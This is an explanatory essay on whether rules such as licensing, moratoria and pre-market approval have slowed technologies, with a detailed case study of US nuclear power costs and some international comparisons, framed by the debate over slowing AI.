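# Historical cases of regulation setting the pace of whole technologies, and what they imply for AI

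## How can one tell whether a rule slowed a technology?

Pacing a technology means using rules or agreements to change how fast people develop or deploy it, without necessarily banning it. Governments and scientists have tried this with power stations, medicines and laboratory techniques. In 2023, public figures signed an open letter asking for a pause in large artificial intelligence (AI) experiments, and people debating whether anyone could slow AI have cited historical cases ever since.

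*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that nobody can hold back a valuable technology for good. The three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a stake in the answer. They say inventions arrive soon after their prerequisites exist, no matter who invents them. For example, Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. They also argue that attempts at restraint mostly fail. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad anyway, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They think nuclear power is not a counterexample, because coal, oil and gas do the same job for nearly the same price. They consider nuclear weapons a better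 test, since these have no substitute, and many countries built them.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that she guesses are valuable and that advanced far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, the genetic modification of humans and much medical research. Grace also doubts that economic incentives drive the development of useful inventions as strongly as people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year.

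These positions are closer than they look. Barnett and his co-authors accept that rules can delay a technology and deny only that rules can prevent one. Grace complains that people treat any delay short of forever as no delay. The remaining dispute is about how many years the delay lasted, at which stage of the work it occurred, and how much of it the rule caused.

Most of the evidence comes from four cases, all centred on the United States. Nuclear power plants there need a federal licence, and the safety requirements for getting one grew for decades. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to halt certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, until they knew more about the hazards. Gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genes into a patient's cells, came under much closer scrutiny after a trial volunteer died in 1999. Since 1962 drug companies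 have had to show that a new medicine is effective as well as safe before they can sell it.

### Which part of a technology a rule slows

A rule can slow research, development, deployment or cost decline while the others continue. Research finds out how something works, development turns the finding into a working product, deployment puts the product into use in quantity, and cost decline is the fall in the price of each further unit. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Such a ban stops development before human testing but leaves laboratory work legal. A licence requirement for reactors affects deployment instead, because utilities have to wait for permission to build while physicists may go on studying fission. Anyone who claims that regulation slowed a field therefore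 has to say what they are measuring, whether papers, trials, approvals, gigawatts or dollars per kilowatt.

The stages do feed one another, and the link that economists have measured most often runs from deployment to cost. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, observed that aeroplanes became cheaper in a regular way as makers built more of them. The relation is known as Wright's law or the experience curve:

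C = C₀ · x^(−b)

Here C is the cost of one unit and C₀ is the cost at the start. Cumulative output, x, is everything made so far as a multiple of the starting amount, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Every doubling of x cuts cost by the same percentage, called the learning rate, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines as 1 − 2^(−b). A negative learning rate means that costs rise as output grows. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) uses a rate of 20% for Wright's aeroplanes, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32. The rate for rockets is similar. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that 1% more cumulative payload went with a 0.34% lower launch cost per kilogram, or about 21% per doubling.

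If unit cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, three doublings bring it to 51% of its starting level (0.8³ = 0.512). If a rule holds the industry to one doubling in the same period, unit cost falls only to 80%. That is 56% higher than it would have been without the rule, even though the rule didn't restrict research or design. Higher prices then reduce demand, which keeps output down further. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that this loop may have affected nuclear power.

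Wright's law, which relates falling costs to cumulative output, forecasts well but is weaker evidence about what causes costs to fall. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws of cost decline on 62 technologies, and Wright's law gave the best forecasts. However, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), which used data on 51 products and technologies, points out that cumulative output typically grows at a fairly steady exponential rate. When it does, plotting cost against output gives the same information as plotting cost against time. If costs fall only because materials or computing improve elsewhere over time, a cap on output won't slow the decline. Causation may also run backwards, since a lower price brings in more buyers and so raises output. *Applying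 endogenous learning models* adds that a simple curve credits production with gains that came from research spending. The curve also holds only for technologies already on the market. Costs may even rise before that point, so the curve is little help in judging a rule that arrives while a field is still in the laboratory.

Evidence from the Second World War avoids some of these problems. The needs of the war determined how many military goods American factories made, so low prices did not cause the output, and production did not simply rise with time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used those conditions to separate the effects of experience and time, and attributed the fall in costs about equally to growing experience and to a time trend. If the same even split held in the worked example, the restrained industry would keep all of the time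 effect and a third of the experience effect, and its unit cost would reach 64% of the starting level instead of the 80% implied by the plain curve. Without the rule, unit cost could have reached 51%, so the rule would still make each unit a quarter more expensive, but that is less than half the increase that the plain curve implies.

A complete halt may do more harm than a cap, because interruptions in production can make an industry lose skills it already had. *A non-autonomous optimal control model of renewable energy production* describes this effect as "forgetting by not doing".

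### The instruments, and who has to prove what

A moratorium is an agreed or imposed halt to a defined activity until a stated condition is met. Under licensing, an activity is illegal until an authority permits that particular facility, firm or project. Under pre-market approval, a company may not sell a product until an authority accepts evidence about its safety or efficacy. All three can stop work before any harm occurs.

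Funding conditions are gentler on paper, because a funder, usually a government agency, pays only for work that follows its rules, and people who find other money may ignore them. In practice, these conditions can be strong. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that public money gives the state unusually strong control over scientific research, because agencies review each proposal and researchers with private funds tend to follow the agencies' lead. A moratorium can also work through funding, as did the American halt to experiments that made dangerous influenza viruses more transmissible.

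Under liability law, a developer needs no permission, but whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards. The law slows a developer only to the extent that the developer or its insurer expects to lose in court.

These instruments differ in who bears the burden of proof. Licensing and pre-market approval require the developer to show safety, while ordinary liability requires the injured party to show harm. With a moratorium, the burden depends on the condition for lifting the moratorium, and if that condition is vague, nobody may be sure what evidence would suffice. Who bears the burden matters most when evidence is scarce, as it usually is for a new technology, because that party then loses by default. Two laws with the same safety standard can therefore lead a technology to develop at very different speeds.

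### The world without the rule

To judge whether a rule slowed a technology, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe. It is also hard to separate the rule's effect from other changes that usually happen around the same time. When a patient dies in a trial, for example, regulators tighten their demands, investors leave and volunteers hesitate within months, and each of these would slow the field by itself. We also cannot assume that the earlier trend would have continued without the rule. There might have been a second accident, or a public backlash and a harsher law, in which case the rule may have kept the field moving.

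Researchers can't observe how a technology would have developed without a rule, so they estimate it indirectly. The easiest evidence to find is a break in a trend. Researchers extend the trend in costs or approvals from before the rule and measure the gap between that projection and what happened. The gap shows that something changed and roughly when, but not what caused the change. If a rule arrives in the same year as an oil shock, either could have contributed to the gap. Firms that expect a law may also change course before it passes, which makes the change harder to date.

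Forecasts made by extending the old trend also become unreliable quickly. Lafond and colleagues compared the experience curve with a simple time-trend model for 51 products. In the time-trend model, the expected squared error of a forecast grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. With five yearly changes, this expression is 1.2 one year ahead and 30 ten years ahead, so the typical error is five times as large. With twenty, the ten-year figure falls to 15. An estimate of how many reactors or medicines a country would have had forty years after a rule depends almost entirely on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

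Comparing countries can help rule out causes that affected all of them. If steel prices rose across the world but the technology slowed only in the country with the strict rule, steel prices don't explain the slowdown. But countries differ in much besides their rules, including who owns the utilities, what rival fuels cost and how easily citizens can sue. Regulators also copy one another and scientists read the same journals, so a strict rule in one large country may slow the field everywhere, and the comparison will then understate the rule's effect. If the work instead moves abroad, the comparison will show a large effect even though the technology as a whole has lost little.

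When a rule is blamed for raising costs, analysts can break the cost into labour, materials, equipment and interest, and see which items grew. This can rule out a cause more easily than it can confirm one. A rule about inspecting welds cannot explain higher land prices, for example. But if labour hours doubled, inspectors may have demanded rework or the contractor may have run the site badly, and the accounts would look the same either way. This method also misses projects that never started, because they leave no accounts.

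Natural experiments come closest to showing whether a rule caused a slowdown. In a natural experiment, an event unrelated to the technology's prospects changes the rule or the volume of production, either for only some producers or at a time they did not choose. Wartime orders did this for American factories. The difference that follows has few other explanations. But natural experiments are rare because legislators do not pass laws at random, and findings from a war economy may not hold in peacetime. There is usually no natural experiment that covers a rule's full effect on a whole technology over several decades, so the best available case combines several weaker kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion.

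### How the cases got onto the list

Even perfect evidence on every famous case would not remove selection bias. Grace chose her technologies because they slowed down, so her list can prove that restraint happens but not how often it works when people attempt it, since the failures are missing. Barnett and his co-authors have the opposite problem, because they chose the printing press, industrial machinery and encryption as cases where restraint failed.

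Counterexamples then tend to be explained away. Barnett and his co-authors concede that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but set it aside because, they argue, one generation is too short a test. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, Drago objects that the position is unfalsifiable because it infers how useful a technology is from the order in which people developed things, so anything that was possible but never developed cannot have been decisively important. The objection is fair, but it also applies to anyone who attributes every stalled technology to restraint, since some were simply bad or expensive.

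The bias does not necessarily favour those who believe in restraint. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that technologies nobody built leave few traces. Nuclear power, recombinant DNA, gene therapy and drug approval are also not a random sample, because each is well known for a rule that occurred close in time to a slowdown or the fear of one. These cases can show how a rule affected a field and roughly how large the effect was, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

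### Early rules and late rules

The timing of a rule affects both what it can do and how well anyone can measure its effects. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the standard statement of the first point in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, it is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, making control expensive and slow. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." One of his examples was the car, which makers could easily have redesigned in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause.

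Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma. He advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can correct, to keep several options open, and to be wary of systems built from a few very large, specialised and expensive units. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read these remedies. The formal model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) assumes that people learn about an irreversible technology partly by using it and partly by waiting. Using it is risky, but waiting means forgoing its benefits in the meantime. Limiting its use now preserves the option of stopping later if people learn that it is harmful. In the model, a speed limit that adapts over time works whatever the developer's preferences or way of learning.

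*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that Collingridge's dilemma is too stark, given the four decades after his examples. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting a known pollutant, which regulators can limit before they understand the technology itself. Other technologies are poorly understood but still easy to control because a small number of competent organisations run them. The article puts civil nuclear power in that group and counts its safety record as a success, but that record doesn't show how the controls affected the pace of building.

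A rule's effect is hard to measure whether the rule comes early or late, a problem similar to Collingridge's dilemma. When a rule comes very early, there is almost no earlier trend to compare with. The recombinant DNA moratorium, for example, came less than two years after the first paper to describe a recombinant molecule. A late rule can be compared with a long record, but by then costs, demand and public opinion are also changing for reasons unrelated to the rule. Nuclear power in the United States, where Collingridge thought the dilemma was strongest, has both the long record and these other possible causes.

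## How much did licensing and safety rules slow nuclear power in the United States?

American utilities ordered no nuclear reactors between 1978 and the late 2000s. Safety rules had multiplied in the decade before the orders stopped, but so had construction costs, and utilities had begun to doubt how much electricity they would need. The orders stopped before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which people often treat as the turning point.

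### The licensing system

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors if they held a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also had the job of promoting nuclear power. The AEC's 1956 Part 50 regulations split licensing into two steps. A utility first applied for a construction permit, which required a basic safety analysis but not a finished design. When the plant was complete, the utility applied for a separate operating licence. As the Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) explains, utilities therefore built plants without knowing whether the AEC would accept the design, and the AEC's requirements could change during construction.

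In 1971 a federal appeals court widened those demands when it ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC had to weigh environmental effects for itself under the new National Environmental Policy Act. According to Ted Nordhaus, who advocates nuclear power and co-wrote a widely cited history of reactor costs, licensing then stopped for two years while the AEC rewrote its rules. Plants finished under the new rules took over two years longer on average and cost about 25% more. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that the ruling affected 88 reactors then in permitting, construction or licensing. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and found that public participation in hearings also had a major impact on licensing and costs, because the regulators could not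 resolve certain issues.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975 and had no duty to promote the industry. The NRC soon replaced the AEC's principle that radiation doses should be "as low as practicable" with a similar one, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA sets no level at which a dose is low enough, so a regulator can ask for more protection whenever more becomes affordable. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that ALARA inevitably drives the cost of nuclear power up to that of its rivals, though he concedes he can't point to any single regulation that explains the high costs. Institute for Progress replies that every other country has adopted ALARA too, as has the US Navy. Some of those countries built reactors far more cheaply, for reasons researchers still dispute, so ALARA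 alone cannot explain the high US costs.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The NRC suspended licensing and then issued hundreds of new requirements on fire protection, back-up cooling, containment and other matters. Many applied to plants already running or half built.

### Orders and cancellations

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA, 1984), in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, calculated for Congress that utilities had cancelled about 110 of the roughly 246 gigawatts of nuclear capacity they had ordered. They cancelled over 100 reactors between 1972 and 1983, and cancelled or indefinitely postponed all 13 they had ordered since 1975.

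Utilities cancelled 71 of 253 reactor orders before construction began and abandoned another 50 during construction, according to a tally by the antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear cited in the Christian Science Monitor's *The bumpy road to nuclear energy*. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. If that share applies to Beyond Nuclear's 121 cancellations, utilities had cancelled about 48 reactors before the accident.

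Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the 1979 Three Mile Island accident halted the growth of the American fleet. But utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident. It may have prevented a recovery, and it probably led utilities to cancel some plants they would otherwise have completed, since 60% of the cancellations came after it. Koomey (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, notes that no reactor received a construction permit in the three decades after 1979. Even so, utilities were already abandoning their most recent orders before the accident, and many of the later cancellations would probably have happened without it.

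Electricity output responded much more slowly than orders. A chart from AEI, the think tank that also published Pielke's article, shows American nuclear generation more than doubling between about 1979 and 1990, because utilities were still completing plants they had begun in the 1970s. Judging the industry by its output would therefore date the slowdown more than ten years too late.

### How a rule became a delay

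Regulators often added a requirement after someone discovered another way a reactor could fail. For example, they had no design rules for tornadoes until a utility applied to build in an area where tornadoes were common. The application led them to realise that the risk was much more widespread than they had assumed. Engineers then had to revise their designs, which added design time for plants that existed only on paper and meant backfitting plants already under construction. Backfitting is applying new safety requirements to plants already designed, under construction or in operation.

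A new rule is harder to meet once construction has begun. If the rule forces a pipe to run through a steel beam, a designer who hasn't ordered the beam yet can draw a hole in it. Once the beam is in place, workers have to cut and reinforce it on site. If the beam can't take a hole, engineers have to redesign the piping, which may then get in the way of something else. Such conflicts occur on any large site, but safety rules also made them slow to fix. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, a crew that found two components in each other's way had to document the conflict, refer it to an engineer and wait for an approved drawing. This took days or weeks, and there were thousands of such changes. Meanwhile, the crew moved to another job, set up there and later moved back.

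A nuclear site could employ up to 5,000 construction workers, so idle time was expensive. The Institute for Progress cites a 1980 study of craft workers who lost 11 hours a week to missing materials or tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. Utilities also often had to use cost-plus contracts, because nobody could say in advance what the finished plant would include. These contracts reimburse a builder's expenses and add a fee, so the builder has little reason to save money.

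A longer build also adds interest. In one of OTA's examples, general inflation is 7%, the prices of nuclear components rise by 9% a year and the utility borrows at 12%. A plant that takes eight years to build then costs 30% more in real terms than its overnight cost (what it would cost if it were finished at once, without interest), and one that takes twelve years costs 48% more. The four extra years add about 14% to the real cost, before counting any redesign or rework. They add about 49% to the dollars the utility has to raise, because that figure includes four more years of inflation.

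Longer builds also gave regulators more time to issue new requirements, which could cause further delays. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the energy analyst Charles Komanoff counted the regulatory guides in which the AEC and NRC set out acceptable ways to design and build reactors. The number grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, or about 17 new guides a year. At that pace, regulators would issue about 87 guides during a five-year build and 174 during a ten-year build. The count is a rough measure of new requirements, because many guides didn't apply to every plant. The AEC had also begun the series only in 1970, and its staff probably used some early guides to write down what they already expected.

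The Congressional Budget Office's *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (1979) found that the time to plan, license and build a plant had grown from 6 or 7 years to 10 or 11 within a decade. *Effects of environmental protection and public safety regulatory practices* attributes half of the average construction delay, or 15 months, to redesign and rework imposed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. However, the study holds the industry responsible for this backfitting, which it considers an inevitable result of how companies chose to commercialise reactors. In the 1960s, utilities ordered many reactors of rapidly increasing size before anyone had much experience running large ones. If they had expanded more slowly, regulators would have discovered many of the same problems with fewer plants under construction.

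### How much of the cost came from the rules

Plants that began construction in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt or less in 2010 dollars, excluding interest. According to the Institute for Progress, plants that began ten years later cost nine times as much. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) gives the same increase and attributes it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's increasingly strict rules. But the later plants were still under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened, so this comparison can't show how much costs had risen before the accident.

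According to Komanoff's figures, which OTA updated, a typical plant completed in 1971 cost $430/kW in 1982 dollars, excluding interest, and one completed in 1978 cost $1,020/kW. Costs had therefore more than doubled before the Three Mile Island accident. For plants due between 1983 and 1987, the median was $1,725/kW. This fourfold rise since 1971 is smaller than the ninefold one partly because Komanoff removed the above-average inflation in nuclear components. The figures for the last group were also utilities' estimates for unfinished plants, and such estimates usually proved too low.

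Some of the increase is easy to trace to rules. Until 1975, nuclear projects could use the same structural steel supports as other construction projects. After that, they needed supports that in one example cost two to three times as much, even though the steel was of the same quality. Quality control procedures accounted for virtually all of the difference. Labour grew more, and its growth is harder to trace to rules. In a series of typical plants, craft labour rose from 3.5 hours per kW for a plant begun in 1967 to 21.6 for plants due in 1982–85. Field and engineering services rose from 1.3 hours per kW in 1967 to 9.2 in 1980. OTA attributes the extra labour both to stricter regulations and to how utilities managed their response to them.

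Pairs of plants built by the same company offer a better test, since the company meant each pair to be identical except for regulatory changes and some improvements in management. Florida Power & Light's St. Lucie 2, completed in 1983, cost about 50% more in real terms than St. Lucie 1, completed in 1976. Commonwealth Edison expected its two Byron reactors to cost about 90% more than the two it had completed at Zion in 1973 and 1974. The basic design barely changed within each pair, so changing rules are the most likely cause of most of the increase. But a general decline in construction productivity would also have raised the cost of the later plants, and two pairs are a small sample.

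In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) estimated a learning rate of −115% from the overnight construction costs of 107 American plants. This means each doubling of cumulative capacity was associated with costs rising to 2.15 times their previous level. At that rate, three doublings would raise costs about tenfold. Like any experience curve, this one doesn't show what caused the increase.

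They then calculated how much each of 61 accounts in a Department of Energy database contributed to the rising cost of one standard plant, a Westinghouse design with four coolant loops. Indirect costs, which include engineering, supervision, purchasing and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the rise between 1976 and 1987, although the reactor design stayed the same. In 1988 the database's compilers listed likely reasons, including new safety rules, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Most of these reasons involve regulation in some way, but the accounts don't show how much of the increase came from regulation and how much from bad planning.

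Eash-Gates and colleagues also modelled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. They calculated its direct cost per watt as:

C = Σ (Vᵢ/Q) · (fᵢpᵢ + wᵢ/vᵢ)

Here Vᵢ is the volume of each part of the structure, fᵢ is the fraction of that volume the material fills, and pᵢ is the material's price. The hourly wage is wᵢ, vᵢ is the volume one worker installs in an hour, and Q is the plant's electrical output. Between 1976 and 1987, vᵢ fell by 40% for steel and 50% for concrete, enough to double the labour cost of each cubic metre of concrete at constant wages. These falls in productivity caused most of the building's cost increase in that period, since its dimensions did not change. After 1987 the main cause was a new Westinghouse design, the AP1000, whose steel shell is five times as thick.

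Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed roughly 30% of the increase in the containment building's cost from 1976 to 2017 to direct interference for safety, such as inspectors interrupting the work. The Institute for Progress mistakenly applies this figure to whole plants between 1976 and 1988. The containment building's direct cost was only 3–4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. Regulation may also have accounted for more than 30% of the increase in the building's cost, because the researchers used their judgement to divide the fall in productivity among several causes and counted changes to the building's design as research and development even when one aim was safety.

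The Institute for Progress also cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% increase in plant cost to regulation between the late 1960s and mid-1970s. That figure is a percentage of the original cost, whereas the 30% is a share of the increase. If a plant's cost rises from 100 to 300, rules that cause 30% of the rise add 60, while rules that cause a 176% increase add 176. The 176% looks high for plants completed in the 1970s, since the cost of Komanoff's typical plant rose by only 137% in total between 1971 and 1978. It is more plausible for plants that received permits in the mid-1970s and opened a decade later. By then the median cost had risen by about 300%, so regulation would have caused nearly three-fifths of the increase.

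Estimates of the effect of Three Mile Island vary even more. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Nordhaus found that plants under construction during the accident and completed afterwards had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of plants completed before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke treats this as the cost of changing rules during construction. However, plants still unfinished in 1979 were more likely to have been slow and troubled projects already. OTA grouped plants by permit date to avoid this bias. The Institute for Progress reports a much smaller direct effect, with the changes required after the accident adding about 10% to the labour cost and 15% to the material cost of a new plant. The changes would have added more to the cost of half-built plants, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

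### Other explanations

Slower growth in electricity demand is the strongest rival explanation for the cancellations, because it would have made many reactors unnecessary under any safety rules. Demand grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, but by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. Over ten years, the earlier rate would roughly double demand, while the later rate would raise it by less than a third. Most utilities had assumed the old trend would continue when they placed their orders, so they ended up with too much capacity. Their average reserve margin, which is spare capacity as a share of peak demand, rose from about 21% in 1973 to 33% in 1982, despite the cancellations.

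But slower demand affected coal plants too, and utilities cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units as coal units between 1972 and 1983. For 1988–91, they still planned to complete about 43 GW of coal capacity and only 11 GW of nuclear. Coal plants took about 58 months to build at the start of the 1970s and 60 months by the end. Nuclear plants with construction permits from 1966–71 took 60 to 80 months on average, while those with permits from 1971–74 took 120. Some utilities slowed construction on purpose because they no longer needed the power, but plants without significant deliberate delays took only about 10 months less than those with them.

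Coal plant costs also give a rough idea of how nuclear costs might have changed without nuclear regulation. OTA estimates that real costs rose about threefold for coal plants and more than fivefold for nuclear plants, while Komanoff's figures show a fourfold rise for nuclear. On these numbers, reactors became between a third and two-thirds more expensive relative to coal plants. Multinational Monitor (1986) similarly reports that the ratio of nuclear to coal capital costs rose from just over 1.0 to over 1.5 during the 1970s. Nuclear fuel was cheaper than coal, so a reactor could cost perhaps 20–40% more to build and still compete. The increase in relative building costs was large enough to remove that advantage.

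This comparison understates the effect of nuclear safety rules in one respect, because regulation also raised coal costs. GAO's *The Effects of Regulation on the Electric Utility Industry* describes how utilities had to install new pollution controls. But the comparison also attributes too much to safety rules, because some of the extra increase in nuclear costs had other causes, such as poor management.

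High interest rates explain part of the utilities' financial trouble. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65% for those begun a decade later. Almost 80% of utilities had bond ratings of AA or better at the start of the 1970s, but fewer than a quarter did by the early 1980s, which made it harder to finance any large plant. Interest can't explain the rise in overnight construction costs, though, because those costs exclude it. *Effects of environmental protection and public safety regulatory practices* nevertheless names interest as the major cause of rising costs, and finds that real costs without interest had stabilised for plants opening after 1973. Komanoff's data contradict the finding that costs stabilised. Plants with permits from around 1967, which mostly opened in 1972–74, cost $400–500/kW in 1982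 dollars, while those with permits from 1970–71, which mostly opened in 1976–78, cost $900–1,300/kW.

Poor management clearly raised costs. Under the same federal rules, the expected cost of Long Island Lighting's Shoreham plant was $3,500/kW, over four times the $840/kW of Duke Power's McGuire plant. Lanouette, in *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*, reports that Shoreham took 12 years and $4.2 billion to complete, and it never entered commercial service. Komanoff found that a plant's cost fell by 8–10% for each site the utility had already developed, so companies did learn from experience. Management explains cost differences between plants of the same period better than it explains the rise in costs over time, since costs also rose for experienced companies. Poor management and changing rules also made each other's effects worse, because badly run sites took longer to adapt to each new requirement.

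Choosing one standard design would not have been enough to keep costs from rising, though the lack of one is another popular explanation. Several vendors sold reactors to dozens of utilities, and almost every plant was different in some way. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the four standard designs with the most capacity and found that costs had risen for all of them, and that the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four cases. The plants within each design still differed, partly because each had to meet the rules in force when it was built, and a utility can't repeat a design exactly if those rules change between plants.

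Slower demand would have ended most orders by the late 1970s even if the rules had stayed the same. The rules and the disruption they caused best explain why nuclear power did so much worse than coal. Judging by the coal comparison and the pairs of similar plants, they probably raised the cost of an early-1980s reactor by between a third and 90%. The top of that range likely includes the effects of some bad management and a general decline in productivity.

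### Vogtle and the lost experience

In the 1990s the NRC offered a one-step process in which a utility submits a complete design and receives a combined construction and operating licence. This process was used for Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the only US reactors both started and finished this century. They were supposed to cost $14 billion but cost about $35 billion. Without interest, the cost was roughly $10,800/kW in 2023 dollars. Pielke puts the total with financing at about $15,700/kW.

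One cause was again a design change required by a new safety rule. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC decided that new reactors had to withstand an aircraft strike, and in 2009 Westinghouse had to change the AP1000's containment building, seven years after applying for approval of the design. The one-step licence also created a new problem, because the NRC had already approved the detailed design and builders needed several further levels of approval to depart from it. The AP1000 turned out to need many changes on site.

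Most of the other causes had less to do with rules. Pielke cites a Department of Energy report that lists incomplete engineering at the start, late deliveries of prefabricated modules, components that failed 40–80% of their tests, and a workforce that had not built a reactor for 30 years. Workers installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than expected under industry guidelines, both at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, a similar project in South Carolina that its owners abandoned in 2017. The builders at Vogtle evidently learned from Unit 3, since Unit 4 went more smoothly and cost less.

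Whether the old rules caused these overruns depends on whether indirect effects count. No regulation from the 1970s made the modules late, but the old rules helped cause the long gap in orders that left the industry without its suppliers and skilled workers. Congress and the NRC have been reforming reactor licensing since 2019, but changing the law can't immediately restore the lost experience.

### What safety the rules bought

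Many of the new rules dealt with real hazards. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay in California, close to the San Andreas fault. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables and disabled safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. Regulators then required better separation and fire barriers. A meltdown occurred at Three Mile Island after relatively few years of reactor operation, although experts had thought one extremely unlikely.

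*Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes how the government tightened inspections and set new training standards for operators after the accident. No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since. The rules probably helped, but utilities also gained experience and improved their own practices, and meltdowns are so rare that a few decades without one can't show how much each change contributed. The Institute for Progress quotes one expert who thinks that good reactor design, training and maintenance do much more for safety than the strict quality requirements for components. If he is right, some of the most expensive rules added little safety.

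Nordhaus believes the rules did little to make an already very safe technology safer. The accident at Three Mile Island exposed the roughly two million people living within 50 miles to an average of about 2 millirem, around a sixth of his figure for a chest X-ray. Long-term studies found no detectable effect on health. But the doses were this low partly because the containment building held in most of the radioactive material, so the accident is evidence that an expensive safety feature worked. We also can't tell from a single accident with few consequences how bad another might have been.

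Slower building also harmed public health, because utilities burned more coal and gas. AI Impacts estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, compared with 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. At those rates, moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear would prevent roughly 20,000 deaths a year, and moving the same amount from gas would prevent about 2,000. The rules account for only part of such a total, since slower growth in demand would have prevented many of the plants anyway. But even a small share of those deaths would be large compared with any detected harm from Three Mile Island.

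## Why did nuclear construction fare differently in other countries?

American reactors became more expensive while the rules, electricity demand and the reactors themselves were all changing. Other countries built similar reactors under different rules, so their records help show how much of the increase came from American conditions and how much from the technology.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers the overnight construction costs of 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58% of all reactors ever built. Earlier studies had covered only 26% of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010, nearly all of them American or French. Costs rose much less steeply in many of the other countries than in the United States, and in some countries and periods they fell. Lovering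 and her co-authors concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive.

*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) used the same data to calculate learning rates before and after costs began to rise in each country. The rates below relate each country's costs to its own cumulative capacity.

| Country | Learning rate before the turn | Learning rate after the turn |
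|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | −102% |
| West Germany | 16% | −62% |
| Japan | 23% | −35% |
| Canada | 19% | −20% |
| France | 28% | −10% |
| India | 2% | −8% |
| South Korea | no reactors yet | 12% |

Nuclear construction costs in the United States slightly more than doubled each time the country's capacity doubled, while French costs rose by only a tenth with each doubling of French capacity. West Germany's increase was closer to the American one than to the French, so steep increases were not unique to the United States.

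### The dispute over the cost data

Two groups of researchers published replies objecting to the use of overnight costs, which exclude the interest a utility pays during construction. *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* (Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues) points out that Lovering's own paper puts interest at 46% of the upfront cost of an average American reactor. *Apples and oranges* (Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip, 2017) answers that financing varies so much between countries and decades that including it would hide any trend in construction costs themselves.

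Including interest would make the United States look even worse beside East Asia, because interest grows with construction time. In the Belfer Center's *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, a seminar at Harvard, the energy researcher Shangwei Liu showed that construction times roughly doubled in the United States and France but stayed short in Japan, South Korea and China. Interest would also make the French cost increase look less mild.

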